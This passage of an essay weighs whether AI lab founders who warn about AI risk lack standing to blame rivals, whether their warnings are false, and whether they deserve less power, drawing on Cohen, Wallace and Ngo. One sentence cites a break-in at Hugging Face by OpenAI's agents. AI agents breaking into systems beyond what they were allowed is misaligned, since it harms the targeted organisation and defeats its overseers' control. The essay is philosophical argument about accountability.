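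The critic's diagnosis can still help estimate the risk. If she has shown that competition leads even careful labs to weaken their safeguards, there is reason to think the risk is higher than it would be with one lab working alone. This is a good use of Fraser's modest method, because the diagnosis is used as evidence and the reason to act on it is that people's lives matter.

Critics who rely on a practice's own norms also risk adopting norms that suit the people who set them. *Oppressive Forms of Life* (2024) considers practices in which subordinated groups have no say in what the practices are for. Most people whom an AI catastrophe would kill have likewise had no say in what a lab counts as careful. A critic who only holds the lab to its own idea of caution may therefore be using a standard that suits the lab. If she defends caution directly, she can ask how much of it those people would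 want.

### Whether the accused can still blame others

Philosophers say that someone lacks standing to blame when the person she blames may reasonably refuse to answer to her, even if she is right. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen described two ways to lose this standing. He started from a BBC interview in which Israel's ambassador to Britain said that nothing could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen argued that even if this was true, the ambassador was badly placed to say it, because others could answer that Israel had done similar things or was partly responsible for the situation that led to such attacks.

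Both answers can be used against the labs. If Anthropic blamed OpenAI for training a dangerous model too soon, OpenAI could reply that Anthropic had done the same. If Amodei blamed competitors for making it hard to slow down, they could reply that he helped start the competition by scaling up OpenAI's models.

R. Jay Wallace, in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), explains what is wrong with hypocritical blame. We all have an interest in avoiding blame because it is unpleasant. A hypocrite exposes others to blame while sheltering himself from blame for the same thing, so he treats his own interest as more important than theirs. This suggests that he can recover his standing by criticising himself as well, as Ngo does when he includes his own downvote in his complaint about the community's silence.

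Philosophers disagree about whether Wallace has identified what is wrong with hypocrisy. Shea says in *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced* that all the usual accounts, including those that appeal to equal standing, face serious objections. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the idea that hypocrites deny moral equality by making exceptions for themselves. Whichever account is right, not every mismatch between words and deeds is hypocrisy. Isserow and Klein note that people sometimes change their minds, or act against their principles through weakness of will. A lab that openly abandoned a policy may have been wrong to do so without being hypocritical.

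Losing standing also matters less than it sounds. People who never joined a lab keep theirs, so a pause campaigner can go on blaming Anthropic whatever its founders have done. The loss affects only blame, so a founder who has lost the right to blame his rivals can still report a danger he has seen. He can also call for a law that binds every frontier developer, and if it would bind his own company too, he isn't making an exception for himself.

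Arguments about standing are also hard to finish. An article that takes up Cohen's title, *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen had no standing to condemn Israel's condemnation of terrorism, because his criticism was ungrounded and motivated by anger. Someone could presumably question that writer's standing next, without anyone discussing whether the original claim was true.

### Whether the warnings are false

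The fact that the people warning about AI are also building it does not show that their warnings are wrong. Concluding that it does is the *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too") fallacy. When a doctor who smokes tells her patients that smoking causes cancer, her habit has no effect on the evidence. Similarly, First Things' *What’s So Bad About Hypocrisy?* points out that when someone breaks his own moral code, the code may still be valid and he may still believe in it.

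Conduct can still be evidence of what people believe. If a doctor who advises against smoking smokes forty cigarettes a day and seems unconcerned, her patients may wonder whether she means what she says. The strength of the evidence from a founder's conduct depends on how differently sincere and insincere people would have behaved in his position.

Suppose, with invented figures, that we were 80% sure a founder believed his own warnings, and that a sincere person would have had a 20% chance of starting a lab and someone only pretending to be worried a 60% chance. When he starts one, our confidence in his sincerity should fall to 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 57%. But many sincere people have thought that somebody careless would build AI if they didn't. If we therefore raise a sincere person's chance of starting a lab to 50%, our confidence falls only to about 77%. So starting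 a lab is weak evidence of insincerity unless the critic can also show that sincere people would have found the case for building at the frontier unconvincing.

Even if she could show that, she would have learned about the founder rather than about AI. Listeners who had only his word for the danger should then give it less weight and look for better evidence. They could ask people with less to gain, such as those who gave something up to leave the labs, or look at events such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One break-in falls far short of proving that AI could kill everyone, but a reader can assess it without deciding whether any founder is a hypocrite.

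### Whether to trust them with less power

In *What just happened?*, Ngo concludes that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted with great power", and that the alignment community has lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds.

We can often decide whom to trust without finding a contradiction. If a surgeon's patients keep dying, the hospital should stop her operating, whatever she has written about her ideals. Similarly, if safety researchers repeatedly made the world more dangerous, that would be a good reason to give them less power, even if they had never claimed to be cautious.

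The contradiction does undermine one common argument for letting careful founders lead, which is that their good aims make good results more likely. If their efforts tend to produce the opposite of what they aim at, their sincerity is no longer a reason to put them in charge. But we would still need to compare them with whoever would have the power instead. Ngo himself credits alignment researchers with unusual earnestness and thinks most capabilities researchers follow local incentives.

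His argument also has a gap, because he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world and so can't be confident that safety researchers made the world less safe. He has better evidence that they reasoned badly about what they were doing and were afraid to criticise powerful people. This justifies some distrust whether or not their ideal defeated itself, because people who hide their doubts from others, or from themselves, are less likely to correct a mistake.

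Ngo thinks the movement has judged trustworthiness by the wrong signs. Some of its members treat large donations or a vegan diet as evidence of good character, but he says altruism and integrity are different things, and gives Bankman-Fried as the example. He finds better evidence in people who stand up to the powerful when few around them do. His short list includes Kokotajlo, the campaigners for a pause and, to some extent, the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman. It also includes Anthropic, for standing up to the Trump administration. So even by Ngo's test, a company can deserve some trust in its dealings with the government but less in what it says about its own part in the race.

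He doesn't automatically trust the people who stayed out, either. He admires the pause campaigners' courage, but doubts that they can reliably tell which of their strategies would push towards a dictator's level of power. He also wants people to state in advance which beliefs a decision depends on, and to say publicly when those beliefs turn out to be wrong or when they change their minds. Outsiders could use these statements to decide how far to trust a founder without having to guess his motives.

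How much to distrust particular people also depends on which kind of failure the critic has proved. If a lab's leaders broke a promise they could have kept, it makes sense to replace them with people who keep promises. If the ideal of putting careful people in the lead defeats itself under competition, careful replacements would face the same pressure and probably do the same things. The critic should then want limits on whoever leads, including anyone she would choose herself.
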